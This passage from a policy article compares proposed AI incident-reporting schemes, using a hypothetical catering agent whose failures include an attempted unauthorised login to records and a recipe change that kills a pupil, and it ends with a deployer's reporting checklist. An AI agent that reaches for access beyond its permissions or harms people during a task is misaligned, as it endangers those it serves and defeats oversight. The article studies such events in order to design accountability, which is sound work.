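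Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance. Hugging Face is a member and helped write the draft. Governments could take part only as observers, with no control, so SAFE would do little for accountability.

SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies may feel differently when they have something embarrassing to disclose. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Jeanmarie argues that taking part in a reporting system can help a company in court by showing that it took reasonable care. That is plausible if the company fixed the fault after reporting it, but much less so if it didn't.

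### The four events under each proposal

The table below shows how the proposals would treat the caterer's four events. The last column covers reporting by rate, as in the tolerances Gomez and colleagues propose.

| Event | CSET's hybrid scheme | The Future Society | SAFE draft | Reporting by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rolls | No report needed | At most a voluntary report | No report | Counted with other errors |
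| Blocked login | Mandatory, as a near miss | Voluntary | Probably reportable, as a near miss | Counted, but easy to overlook |
| 10-cent overcharge | Unclear; parents can send citizen reports | Voluntary | No report | Reported if the rate exceeds the tolerance |
| Pupil's death | Mandatory | Mandatory | Probably no report | Needs its own report |

The proposals differ least on the wrong rolls, which hardly anyone would want reported to an authority. They also differ little on the death, except that SAFE is mainly about security and the agent didn't break into anything. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) says the system would also accept reports of "agent misbehavior", which might include the sauce case, but members' main duties concern unauthorised access and confidential information.

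Reports of the blocked login would be most useful to other caterers and schools, whose security software might not block the next attempt. Under the pattern in the industries Wei and Heim describe, the death would be reported to a regulator and the login to a body that can't impose fines.

The overcharge fits badly into any scheme that treats events one at a time. Few parents will file a report about 10 cents, and a caterer might not notice €200 a day. Under the OECD's definition, which CSET uses, the overcharges could count as one incident, but somebody would still have to add them up. A rule based on error rates would easily cover the overcharges, because the agent gets every bill wrong.

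Rates would also help customers compare companies. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe it is per mile flown. Without such figures, he said, even the most responsible AI company will get blamed for harm that the least responsible one causes.

But rates can hide rare, serious events. A single attempt to open medical records, or a single death, would barely change an error rate calculated over 600,000 lunches a day. A company should therefore have to file a separate report for any event that meets the mandatory threshold, even if it also counts the event in its statistics.

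### Cost, duplication and the lighter category

A caterer with 15 employees has no compliance department, and could have to learn a separate set of rules for each kind of report. NHTSA's estimates for crash reporting imply about two hours per report or update, but carmakers have specialist staff. A caterer might need a lawyer to decide which form to use.

Dixon and Frase want mandatory duties to be proportionate, and say further work should define them by the type and scale of harm and the organisations involved. Small deployers could also send a short first report and leave the technical details to the provider. Exempting them altogether would be a mistake, because the caterer and the school may be the only ones who know that a pupil had an allergic reaction.

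Companies may also have to report the same event several times. After the pupil's death, the caterer, the school, the agent's provider and the model's developer might each write to a different authority. US cybersecurity already has this problem. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that organisations collect different information about flaws in AI systems and leave the person reporting a flaw to distribute that information.

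A common form and a shared incident number would remove much of the repetition, but some overlap is worth keeping. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the government's database and added information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. Similarly, the caterer's account of the allergy list and the provider's account of the update would describe different parts of the same failure.

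The hardest problem is that companies may choose the category with the weakest reporting requirement. If reports are mandatory for deaths but voluntary for "operational failures", the caterer could describe the peanut sauce as an ordering mistake by its staff. Companies have used similar exemptions before. Some American states didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. When states removed this exemption, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to the study that Wei and Heim cite.

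Authorities can make this harder by basing the category on facts that others can check, such as a death or an attempted login, rather than on the company's opinion about the cause. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, makes a related criticism of existing state laws, which require a developer to report only if a whole list of contested conditions is met. Citizen reports provide another check. If a parent reports the death and the caterer has reported only a stock error, the authority has a reason to ask questions. Citizen reports help less with the blocked login, because parents will never hear about it.

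### Questions for a deployer

A deployer that discovers an agent's error could ask the following questions in order. It should answer all of them, because one event can require several reports. The right-hand column separates current and scheduled legal duties in the EU, California and New York from proposals.

| Question | If the answer is yes | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the agent still cause harm? | Stop it, warn the people affected, and save its logs, prompts and permissions | Sometimes, under other laws; SAFE would have its members notify those affected and keep the evidence |
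| 2. Does a law that isn't specifically about AI cover the event? | Report under that law, by its deadline | Yes, already; examples include data protection law and DORA |
| 3. Is the system high-risk under the EU AI Act, and has it led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49)? | Tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, with exemptions for older systems |
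| 4. Did the deployer itself turn the system to a high-risk use? | Check whether it has become the provider and must file the Article 73 report | Yes, from the same dates |
| 5. Was the harm serious, or did the agent deceive people or escape control? | Tell the agent's provider and the model's developer; consider a public report to California, or to New York from January 2027 | No, if the deployer only uses the model; the developer may have a duty |
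| 6. Did luck or a last safeguard prevent serious harm? | Tell the provider and consider a voluntary report | Generally no; CSET would make the report mandatory and the Future Society would keep it voluntary |
| 7. Has the error happened before, or could other customers have the same problem? | Add up the cases that share a cause and send the provider the total | Only in some sectors; DORA makes most financial companies check for recurring incidents each month |
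| 8. Is the answer to all the other questions no? | Correct the error and keep a short note | No |

The caterer can deal with the wrong rolls at question 8. The overcharge leads to question 7, and a call to the provider could reveal that 299 other caterers have the same problem. The blocked login leads to questions 1 and 6, because the agent might try another password tomorrow.

Food safety law may well require a report of the death, whether or not an AI agent chose the sauce. The caterer has no duty to report it under the AI Act, even after 2027, because planning school lunches isn't a high-risk use. But if the agent runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the model's developer may have to report the death to the EU's AI Office. The developer may not learn that its model was involved until the caterer tells it that an agent changed the recipe.
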